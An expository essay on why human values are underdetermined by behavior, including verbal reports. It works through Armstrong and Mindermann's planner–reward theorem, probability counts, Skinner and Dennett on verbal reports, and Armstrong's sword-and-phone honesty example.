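# Verbal Reports as Behavior: Why Asking People What They Value Leaves Their Values Underdetermined

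## Why behavior alone does not reveal values

Value inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from evidence about that person. Economists have done it since the 1940s under the name of revealed preference, inferring buyers' preferences from their purchases. Computer scientists took up the same problem around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and estimates the goal behind them. Both fields work mainly from actions. In ordinary life people rely at least as much on speech, and when a friend's actions are puzzling, they usually ask about them. But talking is also behavior, so asking may run into the same problems as inferring values from actions. This section first considers how serious those problems are when the person says nothing.

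### Policies, rewards and planners

Suppose Ruth drinks coffee on mornings when she is tired and water on mornings when she is rested. A full description of what she does in every situation is her *policy*, π. The formalism represents her values as a *reward function*, R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. When she is tired, coffee might get 1 and water 0. A *planner*, p, is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of Ruth's competence and all her failings. If she chooses flawlessly, her planner selects whatever scores highest, but if she acts from habit, it may select coffee however badly coffee scores.

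A planner and a reward function together make one complete interpretation of Ruth, called a *planner–reward pair*. The pair is *compatible* if it produces exactly the policy she follows, that is, if $p(R)=\pi$. An observer can see π but never p or R. In one compatible pair, Ruth likes coffee and gets what she likes. In another, she would prefer to drink less coffee but cannot wake up without it. A helper would buy her beans under the first interpretation but try to wean her off coffee under the second.

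This way of dividing up an agent comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018). Its basic theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the two readings of Ruth are a tiny sample of the possible ones. To prove this, let the planner p ignore the reward function and always output the policy π. Then $p(R)=\pi$ whether R favors coffee, penalizes coffee, or counts only the pigeons in the yard. Conversely, for any planner and any policy that planner can produce, some reward function yields the policy. Compatibility with Ruth's policy therefore puts no limit on what she values and very little on how she chooses.

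Mathematicians call results like this no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no method can succeed without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann connect theirs to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Here the "ought" corresponds to Ruth's reward function and the "is" to her behavior.

### Three degenerate readings and a mirror image

Three compatible pairs are easy to build but absurd as accounts of a person. They use a *greedy* planner, $p_g$, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function, $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to whatever the policy does in a situation and 0 to everything else. They also use the negative of a planner, which treats each reward function as if its sign were reversed: $-p(R)=p(-R)$.

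| Pair | Reading of Ruth | What serving her would mean |
|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | She values nothing, and her coffee is a reflex | Any outcome is as good as any other |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | She values doing exactly what she does, and does it perfectly | Keep everything as it is, mistakes included |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | She dislikes everything she does, and always picks the worst option | Stop her from doing any of it |

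The last row works because its two minus signs cancel, and they cancel for any pair. If $(p,R)$ is compatible, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, so $(-p,-R)$ is compatible as well. This general sign flip is harder to dismiss than the rows of the table because it applies even to the most sensible and detailed account of Ruth that anyone could write, including all her tastes and lapses. The flipped account is just as detailed and produces the same behavior on every morning of her life, but it reverses what she wants.

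### Why more observation does not help

Watching Ruth for longer would not settle which of these readings is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of her policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. In a forum version of the argument, Armstrong also lets the observer inspect the wiring of her brain, so far as it determines what she does. (Elsewhere, he and Mindermann use the example of a poker player to suggest that an agent's inner workings might provide some further clue.) In Bayesian terms, two compatible pairs give every observation the same probability, so no observation can change the odds between them.

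Physics has rival theories of this kind, but the choice between them makes little practical difference. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favor one theory over the other, and an engineer could use either to build the same bridge. The choice matters for values because a helper would act on the reward function, and pairs that agree on every prediction can call for opposite actions. A commenter on the post, who supplied the coffee case, gives heroin as a more troubling example. Most people do not take heroin, perhaps because they do not want it. But perhaps they do want it, as their behavior after a first dose would suggest, and their abstinence so far is an error that a helpful machine ought to correct.

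Specialists in inverse reinforcement learning usually worry about a milder ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze what an observer can recover after assuming a definite link between reward and behavior, such as that the agent always acts optimally. Several reward functions typically remain, but Skalse and Abate report, citing earlier work by Cao and colleagues, that data from more than one environment can rule some of them out. The extra environments help only because the observer has assumed a fixed planner. If the planner is also unknown, a new environment only reveals more of the policy, which every compatible pair of planner and reward function already predicted correctly.

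The problem also arises without the idealization of a fixed policy that the observer knows exactly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found a close parallel for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. In Xing's model, the log-odds of picking one option over another equal $\eta+\beta\Delta$, where Δ is how much better the option is by the chooser's considered judgment, β is how much attention the chooser gives to that difference, and η is a default pull from habit, ordering or salience. Suppose Ruth, offered coffee or tea, takes coffee 73 percent of the time, which makes the log-odds about 1. Coffee may be better for her by 1, with β at 1 and no default pull. Or tea may be better by 3, with β still at 1, and a default pull of 4 toward coffee outweighs that difference. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the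 observed frequencies exactly. More choices of the same sort cannot separate the explanations, and a Bayesian prior can do so only if it already contains a restriction that separates them.

### How bad a wrong guess could be

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the cost of guessing wrong by *regret*: the value that the best course of action would have brought, minus the value that the chosen course did bring, both scored by the person's true reward function. Their bound on it comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied a machine that receives a possibly corrupted version of its true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's flawed behavior as a corrupted signal of the same kind and carry the theorem across. If $h$ is the course of action that a helper follows, then

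$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(h,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{h',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(h',R).$$

Whatever the helper does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes the helper's regret at least half the worst possible regret.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a helper chooses whether Ruth drinks coffee or water on each of 30 mornings. Her true reward may be 1 for each coffee and 0 for each water, but her behavior does not rule out the mirror image, 1 for water and 0 for coffee. If the helper serves coffee 20 times, the regret is 10 if she likes coffee and 20 if she likes water. The two regrets add up to 30 however often the helper serves coffee, so the larger is at least 15. In general, let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any course of action can collect under a reward function R. A course that collects G has a regret of M − G under R and G − m under the mirror image. These always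 sum to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the R that maximizes M − m gives the bound.

This is a worst case. Observation alone cannot rule out that helpers will do half as badly as they possibly could, but the result gives no probability that they will. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because once every form of corruption is allowed, nothing ties the observed reward to the true one. A NeurIPS referee who reviewed an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) thought that this part added little to the 2017 theorem, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize the claim about simplicity.

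### Whether simplicity can choose

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not rule out a planner that ignores its input. This is the bolder claim, because no-free-lunch theorems usually no longer apply once an observer prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones, and such a planner looks like the kind of contrived hypothesis that this preference should exclude.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. One short instruction (apply p to R) recovers the policy from any compatible pair, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs add only a line or two to the policy, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy" or "give a point for following this policy, then maximize points." These pairs are therefore within a small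 constant of the minimum complexity. The proof assumes that the programming language can express these few operations briefly. This assumption is needed because someone could design a language in which the one sensible account of Ruth has the code "0" and every rival runs to millions of digits. Under the same assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that flipping both signs makes little difference to complexity, so $(-p,-R)$ is about as simple as $(p,R)$. They also sketch an extension to measures that penalize slow programs as well as long ones. It holds for the zero-reward pair without further assumptions, and for the other two if planners have access to the source code of a reward function.

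Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their support for this is informal. A sensible account has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An adequate planner would need the right figure for each product and each person. Judgments about what counts as rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and a person's view of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible account contains a great deal of information beyond the policy. They add that people have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior and have not found one.

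Critics have found this step under-argued, with some justice. These considerations show that a sensible account of Ruth is complex, but her policy is complex too, and the sensible account could itself be the shortest program for that policy. If she really has tastes and a fallible way of pursuing them, the most compact way to generate her behavior might be to write down both, and the reflex reading would then be the same program with some extra code. The conjecture's defenders reply that the sensible pair contains more information. It determines, for nearly every situation, how far Ruth falls short of what would be best for her, whereas in the degenerate pairs that shortfall is the same everywhere. Unless some short calculation can derive the shortfalls from the policy, the sensible pair has to be longer. This reply seems to assume what it needs to show, since if the sensible pair is the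 shortest program for the policy, specifying the shortfalls adds no length. The same NeurIPS referee complained that the draft made a strong complexity assumption without justifying it, but still expected the central claim to hold and raised the paper's score after reading the response.

The sign flip does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose the sensible pair is the simplest of all and its mirror image takes ten more bits to describe. The usual prior halves the probability for every added bit, so it makes the sensible reading about a thousand times likelier. But a change of programming language can reverse a ten-bit difference. A language whose basic search instruction finds the minimum instead of the maximum might favor the mirror image, even though nothing about Ruth had changed. It is less certain how far this applies to the simplicity preferences in practical machine learning. Rohin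 Shah, an AI researcher who wrote an introductory note to Armstrong's forum version, considers the proof specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggestive about other techniques.

### Normative assumptions

Something besides observation has to choose, then, and simplicity is at best a shaky candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann's name for what is missing is a *normative assumption*: an assumption about the reward function, the planner or both that nobody can derive from observation and that favors some compatible pairs over others. "Ruth mostly picks what she likes" is one. People must share a good many of them, since they judge each other's wishes and weaknesses all day long and often agree. (Whether such assumptions find out a person's values or partly define them is a further question.)

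Methods in use already make assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes economists and computer scientists as both trying to infer the reward function that supposedly governs the behavior of rational "experts". Rationality is a strong assumption that is useful for many purposes, but it treats every regular failing as a preference. It implies that someone who keeps missing deadlines likes to miss them. Shah, interviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, used this example to explain why a helper needs to learn people's systematic biases, so that it concludes it should help them meet the next deadline.

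What an observer can infer about an agent's values from its behavior depends on what the observer assumes about how the agent chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning how to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall dwindles over time, the observer can in general infer at most which action the agent prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the others. If the observer instead assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often in a precise mathematical proportion, the observer can recover the whole reward function to within a bounded error. The paper acknowledges that this second assumption is false of humans. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behavior will ever be entirely accurate, so for them the practical question is how much inaccuracy an inference can tolerate.

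A commenter on Armstrong's forum version argued that everyday behavior can rule out some reward functions. He described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich with it. He could have stabbed himself instead, so any reward function that prefers the stabbing can be rejected. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but he worried about how many would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. He thought that anyone who kept adding examples until only the sensible one remained would in effect have written it by hand. The commenter replied that a modest set of examples might discard most of the harmful candidates, which could be good enough. Neither of them had a worked-out set of constraints to test.

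Most people would find the dispute a little odd, because a helper who wants to know whether Ruth enjoys her coffee or feels stuck with it can ask her. She may well answer that she has been trying to cut down since March.

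## The argument that speech is one more action

Ruth's remark about cutting down seems to settle whether she likes her coffee or feels stuck with it. She is in a better position to know than anyone else, and the remark answers the question directly, which her trips to the kitchen never do. The objection to relying on it is short. Making the remark was something Ruth did, so a complete description of what she does already includes it. In steps, the argument runs:

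1. An utterance is an action. Speaking, writing, nodding and ticking a box are all things a person does in a situation.
2. A policy covers every action in every situation. Ruth's policy therefore includes what she would answer if a friend, a doctor or a machine asked her about coffee.
3. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof makes no use of what the actions are.
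4. So for any reward function, some planner produces everything Ruth does and everything she says.

Rohin Shah stated the heart of this in 2018, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, where he observed that the things people say and the things they do both count as human behavior. (He hoped that an added assumption, that words and deeds should mostly agree, might help.)

The third premise is Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The planner in their proof ignores its input and can output sentences as well as cups of coffee. Their setup requires a finite list of actions, and a language has infinitely many possible sentences, but Ruth can speak one word at a time from a finite vocabulary. The situation then has to include what she has said so far, which Armstrong and Mindermann allow, since a situation in their model can contain the whole history up to that point. Including the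 history also covers people who give a different answer the second time someone asks.

Most objections will be to the first premise, because speech is about something. When Ruth says "I'm trying to cut down", she makes a claim about what she wants, which she doesn't do by drinking coffee. This is compatible with the argument, which requires only that speaking is an action, whatever else it may be. The sounds alone don't settle what a sentence means or whether it is true, so an observer who relies on these facts has to bring them in from elsewhere, as most listeners do without noticing.

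The argument also does not depend on anyone lying. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers asking humans about their values, and his first objection is that people lie, mislead and have biases. But even in a town where nobody had ever told a lie, every reward function would still be compatible with each resident's policy, and nothing the residents said or did would prove to an outsider that they were sincere.

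In the comments on Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai suggested that a machine could learn a person's values in two stages. It would first find out how the person wants their life to go while they are still working out what they value, which might include having a safe place to think and talk. It would then learn the rest only from how the person would behave in lives of that kind. Shah applied the argument to this proposal, replying that answers about how one wants one's life to go are a very small part of the human policy, and that giving them a special role assumes people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about this. He thought this assumption was better than most but could be false. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting the machine argue with them about what they care about. Wei Dai agreed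 about the risk and admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about how their own life should go.

### Three readings of "I value honesty"

Suppose Ruth says "I value honesty" whenever the subject comes up, and returns the extra money when a shopkeeper gives her too much change. This behavior has degenerate readings much like those of her coffee drinking.

She may value nothing. In that case, her sentence is a reflex, like saying "bless you" after a sneeze, and so is handing back the money. The pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ represents this case.

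Or she may like saying those three words. Under $(p_g, R_\pi)$ she gets a point for saying them when the subject comes up and a point for returning the change, and she doesn't care about truth or trust. A helper couldn't improve her score, because she already gets every point available.

Or her planner may pursue the opposite of her aims. In the sensible account $(p,R)$, she values honesty, usually acts on it and says so. If we reverse both signs, she wants to keep the shopkeeper's money and tell her friends that honesty means nothing to her, but she keeps doing the opposite of what she wants. Her lie about a friend's haircut, which was a lapse in the first account, is now one of the few times she did what she wanted.

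If a skeptical friend asked Ruth whether she really meant it, she would say yes. All three readings already account for that answer and everything else she would say under questioning.

Most people would dismiss the taste for saying three words at once, because nobody cares about that sort of thing. A commenter on *Normative assumptions* raised a similar problem about money pumps. A money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with circular preferences steadily poorer, is a standard way of showing that such preferences are irrational. But a person who enjoyed trading in circles would just be spending money on something they like. Calling the trades a mistake requires an account of the sort of things people care about, and the commenter agreed with Armstrong that no amount of data about a person's policy provides one.

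Watching how speech changes under outside influence does not settle what the speaker values either. Armstrong describes a toy agent that presses button X until an outsider throws a switch, and then presses button Y. The agent may want X pressed, in which case the switch overrode its wishes, much as coercive brain surgery would. It may have wanted Y all along, and the switch released it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may have changed which button gives it pleasure. Suppose we add a screen to this agent that displays "I prefer X" before the switch and "I prefer Y" afterwards. If the switch worked like surgery, the later message is a result of the interference. If it was a release, the earlier message was mere compliance. If it changed the agent's tastes, both messages were true. The same three explanations are possible when someone talks differently about her drinking after a month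 in a clinic or a cult.

### Counting the interpretations

The theorem shows that speech cannot rule out any reward function. Counting the possible interpretations shows that speech also does not make some reward functions more probable than others, provided the observer starts by treating all the interpretations alike.

Suppose there are $k$ candidate reward functions and $m$ possible policies. A planner assigns one of the $m$ policies to each reward function, so there are $m^k$ possible planners and $k\,m^k$ planner–reward pairs.

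The observer now learns the policy π. For a given reward function R, a planner fits if it turns R into π. This fixes one of the planner's $k$ choices and leaves the other $k-1$ free, so $m^{k-1}$ planners fit. The number is the same for every reward function. If all pairs were equally probable beforehand, then

$$P(R\mid\pi)=\frac{m^{k-1}}{k\,m^{k-1}}=\frac1k,$$

which is the probability each reward function had at the start.

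In the smallest case, there are two possible reward functions, since Ruth prefers either coffee or water. At first the observer sees only what she drinks, so there are two policies and four planners: always drink coffee, always drink water, drink what she likes, and drink what she dislikes. The observer then sees her drink coffee. If she prefers coffee, the planners that fit are "always coffee" and "what she likes." If she prefers water, they are "always coffee" and "what she dislikes." Two planners fit each preference, so the odds are even.

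Now the observer also asks which she prefers, and she says "coffee." A policy then consists of a drink and an answer, so there are four policies and 16 planners. If she prefers coffee, a planner fits when it makes a coffee-lover drink coffee and say "coffee." It can assign any of the four policies to a water-lover, so four planners fit. If she prefers water, four planners fit for the same reason.

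| | Deeds only | Deeds and words |
|---|---|---|
| Possible policies | 2 | 4 |
| Planners | 4 | 16 |
| Planner–reward pairs | 8 | 32 |
| Compatible pairs in which she prefers coffee | 2 | 4 |
| Compatible pairs in which she prefers water | 2 | 4 |
| Probability that she prefers coffee | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Her answer was informative in that the drink and the answer together eliminate 24 of the 32 pairs, whereas the drink alone eliminates four of eight. But the eliminated pairs are evenly divided between the two preferences, as they would have been if she had said "water."

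Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, state the general point using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. They write $H(R,p)>H(\pi)$, meaning that an agent's reward function and planner together contain more information than its policy. In the example, the reward function contains one bit throughout. Asking the question raises the information in the policy from one bit to two, so the observer learns one more bit about Ruth. But it also raises the information in the planner from two bits to four, which leaves the observer with two more bits to find out.

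The example gives Ruth no preferences about speaking, but adding them doesn't change the result. Suppose she may also prefer saying "coffee" or saying "water," regardless of which she prefers to drink. There are then four reward functions and 256 planners, of which 64 fit each reward function. Each reward function has a probability of 1/4, and she prefers drinking coffee in two of the four, so the probability that she prefers drinking coffee is still 1/2.

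The weak point of the count is the uniform prior, which gives "drinks what she dislikes" as much weight as "drinks what she likes." Under this prior, values and behavior are unconnected, which hardly anyone believes about people. An observer who held it could not predict what Ruth would do even after learning her true values, so the observer also could not learn her values from what she does.

A more ordinary observer might be 90 percent confident that Ruth drinks what she likes and says what she likes, and spread the remaining 10 percent evenly over all the planners. After seeing her drink coffee, this observer would be 95 percent sure that she prefers coffee, and hearing her say so would raise that to about 97 percent. But an observer who was 90 percent confident that she reverses her preferences in both drink and speech would become 97 percent sure that she prefers water, given the same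 evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the probability of a policy given a reward function, $P(\pi\mid R)$, is undefined until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Speech can be good evidence for an observer who already has a view of how values lead to speech. These two observers disagree about how Ruth's values lead to her speech, and nothing she says or does can settle that disagreement.

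### Verbal reports in behaviorism and the study of consciousness

Psychologists treated speech as behavior long before anyone wrote about planners. In *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, B. F. Skinner (1945) complained that behaviorism, the school that studied people through their observable behavior, had never finished its account of verbal reports, because it had trouble with reports of private events. A psychologist can point to the light that prompts someone to say "that's a red light," but not to the ache that prompts "my tooth aches." Excerpts in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* show that Skinner thought the usual response, inferring the private event from the report, was backwards. He thought a science of behavior should predict the report from independent knowledge of whatever prompts it.

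Skinner asked instead how anyone learns to make such reports. The people who teach a child the word "ache" cannot feel the child's tooth. According to a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation also reproduces, they can reward the word when it goes with something public, such as a swollen jaw, or the child can carry over a word learned from public things to a private event that partly resembles them, as when a pain is "sharp." Skinner believed this was why people had never developed a uniform vocabulary for private events. In his book *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he extended the approach to speech in general. On this account, "I want coffee" may be a request that has become habitual because it has brought coffee in the past, and it need not describe any inner state.

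Ruth learned to say "I'm trying to cut down" from people who could see her cups but not her wishes, which is a concrete reason to doubt that her words track her values closely. But this is an empirical claim about how people learn to talk, and it could be wrong. The argument from planners would apply even to someone who had learned to speak in a way that tracked her values perfectly. Skinner also wanted to predict what people say. The theorem assumes that the observer can already do that without error, and people's values are still underdetermined.

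The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2003) comes closer to the argument from planners in *Who's On First?*, where he defends heterophenomenology, a method of studying another person's conscious experience from the outside. Its primary data are the raw sounds of the subject's utterances. The researcher interprets these as speech acts, such as reports and requests, and uses them to list what the subject believes about their own experience, without assuming that the beliefs are true. Dennett admits that this can seem creepy. If someone burst into his laboratory to warn him of a fire, a strict heterophenomenologist would write down that the subject believes the building is on fire, and ask what that is like.

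Dennett argues that good experimenters already work this way. For example, Roger Shepard and his students showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object from different angles. Most people said that they turned one of the figures around in their mind's eye. Shepard measured their response times, which rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, by about one second for every 60 degrees in practiced subjects. Other psychologists still proposed explanations that involved no turning of images, and the dispute was ongoing when Dennett wrote. He points out that the experiments would have been unnecessary if sincere reports were enough to establish how people did the task.

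Dennett assumes that speakers are capable of meaningful communication, which the argument from planners does not assume. In a footnote, he says that because researchers must presuppose this, getting from sounds to beliefs requires theory, but only in a minimal sense. The presupposition may be minimal for a student of consciousness, but it already excludes the reading on which "I value honesty" is a reflex. Even with it, the catalogue shows only that Ruth believes she values honesty. Dennett gives speakers complete authority over how things seem to them but none over what is happening in them, so a helper would still have to decide whether Ruth is right about herself.

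David Chalmers, another philosopher of consciousness, objects that most scientists are less neutral than this and treat reports as a reasonable guide to experience unless they have a specific reason for doubt. Dennett challenged him to name an experiment that this approach would permit and heterophenomenology would not. Chalmers conceded that both views accommodate the same experiments, but said they differ over how to interpret the results. In much the same way, two compatible pairs fit the same behavior but differ in how they explain it.

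### Whether speech comes from a separate system

Talking and acting may depend on different mechanisms. Perhaps Ruth reaches for the coffee out of habit but uses considered judgment to answer questions. If both mechanisms start from the same values, an observer might learn something about those values from her speech and actions together that neither could establish alone.

To model speech and action as separate systems, we can give Ruth one planner for drinks and another for answers, both working from the same reward function. With two possible reward functions, there are four possible planners for drinks and four for answers, or 16 combinations. These are the same 16 planners as before, because a rule that assigns a drink and an answer to each reward function is a rule for drinks together with a rule for answers. The earlier count therefore already allowed speech and action to be separate,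 and four of the combinations still fit each preference. Separating the systems only replaces one unknown planner with two. If the speech system also has values of its own, there is a second unknown reward function as well, and Ruth's answers might reveal those values perfectly but reveal nothing about the values behind the rest of her behavior.

Two witnesses are useful to a court if it knows something about them, such as that they had no chance to agree on a story. Similarly, separate systems would help an observer who knew that the faults in Ruth's speech were independent of the faults in her actions. Psychologists' experiments on how well people know their own motives may make this assumption more or less plausible. But to score a report as accurate, an experimenter needs a standard for what the person really wanted, and more reports and choices can provide one only with further assumptions.

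### Why people seem to manage it anyway

The argument can also seem to rule out something people do every day. They work out what their friends want from much less than a complete policy, and they often agree with one another about it.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can infer one another's goals. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so they attribute this success to shared normative assumptions. In the comments on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah wrote that people do surprisingly well at inferring goals and that he did not know why, though they might be born with a suitable prior. A commenter doubted that people could do it at all in the hardest case. If told that one business owner was maximizing profit and another was trying to maximize losses and failing perfectly, the commenter would not expect to be able to tell which was which. Shah replied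 that he would disbelieve the description of the second owner, because he had a strong prior that people aim at things they want. That prior is sensible for business owners, but his reply confirms that the inference depends on it.

Another commenter suggested that people understand each other by using their own brains to simulate similar ones, and said as evidence that people have more trouble inferring the goals of someone whose brain works very differently. If this is right, it complicates Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the shared assumptions do not come from observation. Ruth's friend may have learned from her own experience what it is like to want coffee while trying to give it up, and introspection is arguably a kind of observation. But their theorem concerns an observer who has only someone else's policy. The friend still has to assume that Ruth is like her, and Ruth's behavior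 cannot establish that.

The success of everyday judgments is weaker evidence than it looks. Friends who share assumptions would agree whether or not those assumptions were true. Successful predictions don't show which compatible pair is correct, because every compatible pair predicts the same behavior. The sensible account may be by far the easiest for people to use, which is a good reason to use it for prediction, but that doesn't show that it has Ruth's values right. When a friend says "you're sick of coffee, aren't you?" and Ruth agrees, her agreement is another utterance, and so one more action.

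In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong illustrates how much these judgments depend on a sense of what matters. He imagines three experiments in which something shifts the price a buyer will pay. In the first, the buyer has just heard an irrelevant number. In the second, the seller has insulted or complimented the buyer. In the third, the insults or compliments and the buyer's decision will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong had not run these experiments, though he was willing to bet that compliments would raise the price. If the same shift occurred in all three, he would call it a bias in the first, perfectly rational in the third, and somewhere in between in the second. His verdict on the same behavior changes because people regard random numbers as irrelevant to what they want and public humiliation as highly relevant.

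Many of these assumptions are so familiar that nobody thinks to state them. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. An onlooker concludes that the person is angry and that being angry is not a good thing, and would be puzzled to hear that these conclusions required an assumption. They add that programmers may build such assumptions into a system without realizing it when they correct "obvious" errors in its data. Ordinary conversation relies on the same kind of assumption. When Ruth says she is trying to cut down, most listeners take for granted that she is telling the truth.

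## What assuming honesty rules out: a worked example

Listeners who take Ruth at her word rely on a version of the *honesty assumption*, which holds that a given class of statements about a person's values is true.

In 2017, Armstrong worked out how much an assumption of this kind achieves, in the first of two posts titled *Normative assumptions*. He chose to trust expressions of regret, meaning regret in the everyday sense, not the lost reward described earlier. He chose regret because it is one of the main ways people figure out what they wanted. For example, someone who is sorry to have missed a party concludes that they wanted to go.

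### Two gifts and two remarks

In Armstrong's example, a person has an even chance of receiving a sword or a phone. Suppose the person is Ruth. Once she has her gift, she says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift." Her policy is to say she is happy after the sword and unhappy after the phone. Her reward function has four weights, any of which may be negative:

- α is how much she prefers getting the sword to getting the phone.
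- β is how much she prefers saying "happy" to saying "unhappy," whichever gift she has.
- γ is an extra preference for saying "happy" that applies only if she has the sword.
- δ is an extra preference for saying "happy" that applies only if she has the phone.

Only α concerns the gifts. The other three weights apply to remarks as actions with no meaning attached, so the observer does not start by assuming that her words describe her wishes.

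To get a total, we score each comparison +1 or −1 depending on which side of it happened, and count γ or δ as 0 when the other gift arrived.

| Gift | Remark | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sword | "happy" | α + β + γ |
| Sword | "unhappy" | α − β − γ |
| Phone | "happy" | −α + β + δ |
| Phone | "unhappy" | −α − β − δ |

Armstrong allows only two planners: a fully rational one, *p*, which always picks the higher total, and its negative, −*p*, which always picks the lower. If Ruth is rational, then her saying "happy" after the sword means that α + β + γ ≥ α − β − γ. The α's cancel, which leaves γ ≥ −β. Her saying "unhappy" after the phone means that −α − β − δ ≥ −α + β + δ, which leaves −β ≥ δ. Together,

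$$\gamma\ \ge\ -\beta\ \ge\ \delta.$$

If she is anti-rational, both inequalities reverse, and γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

α does not appear in either condition. By the time Ruth speaks, her gift has already been chosen at random, and her remark cannot change it. Whether she longs for the sword or hates it, her preferences about speaking would account for her remarks.

### What honesty removes

We now also assume that her remarks are true. If she is happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone, she values the sword at least as much as the phone, so α ≥ 0. Setting aside indifference, her remarks alone were consistent with four kinds of person, and assuming honesty rules out those in the bottom row.

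| | Rational | Anti-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the sword | Means to tell the truth, and does | Means to lie, and fails |
| Wants the phone | Means to lie, and does | Means to tell the truth, and fails |

Assuming honesty does not rule out the failed liar. On this reading, as Armstrong describes it, she wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but bungles the lie. Everything she says is true, so she satisfies the assumption.

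She remains possible because the observer has assumed only that Ruth's statements are true, and people usually mean something more by honesty. Suppose the observer assumed instead that Ruth always *tries* to tell the truth. That would rule out both liars but leave the woman who wants the sword and says so, and the woman who wants the phone and fails to say so. These two are mirror images, with the planner and every weight reversed, so this assumption alone would leave α as open as before. An observer needs both assumptions to be left with the Ruth most people would recognize.

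The weak inequality also allows α = 0, which brings back the three degenerate readings from the coffee example, in which Ruth does not care which gift she gets. Requiring α > 0 would remove all three, and it seems closer to what "happy" and "unhappy" mean. But if planners other than Armstrong's two are allowed, a person could love swords and still speak by pure reflex, because assuming honesty restricts what Ruth values but not how she chooses.

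In the second *Normative assumptions* post, Armstrong distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision, such as "Why didn't I stop to think?" Ruth would express the second kind if she chose the phone and then said she had known it was a mistake. An observer who believed her would learn something about her planner as well as her reward function.

### Letting her go after the sword

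So far Ruth has only talked. Suppose she can also act to make the sword more likely, and she does. Without the honesty assumption, her action still doesn't determine α, even though it looks like good evidence that she wants the sword. Let α = −1, β = 0, γ = 4 and δ = −1. The first column of numbers below gives her totals.

| Gift and remark | Weights −1, 0, 4, −1 | Weights 1, 0, −4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
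| Sword, "happy" | 3 | −3 |
| Sword, "unhappy" | −5 | 5 |
| Phone, "happy" | 0 | 0 |
| Phone, "unhappy" | 2 | −2 |

A rational Ruth with these weights would praise the sword (3 is better than −5) and complain about the phone (2 is better than 0). Looking ahead, she would go after the sword, because 3 is better than 2. Yet as a gift she would rather have the phone. She enjoys praising swords so much that she is willing to own one to do it. Some people similarly book a fashionable restaurant mainly to talk about it afterwards.

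Assuming honesty rules out this reading, because α is negative. Armstrong then reasons that if Ruth says she wanted the sword, she is rational if she tried to get it and anti-rational if she tried to avoid it. Seeking the sword favors the rational reading but does not quite prove it. Reversing all four weights gives the last column of the table, where an anti-rational Ruth picks the lowest total at each step. She would praise the sword (−3) and complain about the phone (−2). She goes after the sword because −3 is lower than −2. Here α is 1, so her remarks are true. She wants the sword and gets it, but only because she is trying to end up with the worst result, which is praising the sword.

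This reading needs rather extreme weights. An anti-rational Ruth seeks the sword only if α + β + γ ≤ −α − β − δ. β + δ cannot be negative for her, so −(β + γ) ≥ 2α. What she says about the sword has to matter to her at least twice as much as which gift she gets. In the table, the remark makes a difference of 8 and the gift a difference of 2. An observer who assumes that people care more about gifts than about their own remarks can therefore rule her out, provided α is above zero. This is another normative assumption. It seems safe enough for swords and phones, but less safe when the remark might hurt someone.

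Ruth could also be inconsistent in a more believable way. She has two decisions to make, and she could be rational about getting things but anti-rational about speaking. In that case she wants the sword and obtains it competently, then means to keep quiet about her delight but blurts it out. This is consistent with both honesty and her pursuit of the sword.

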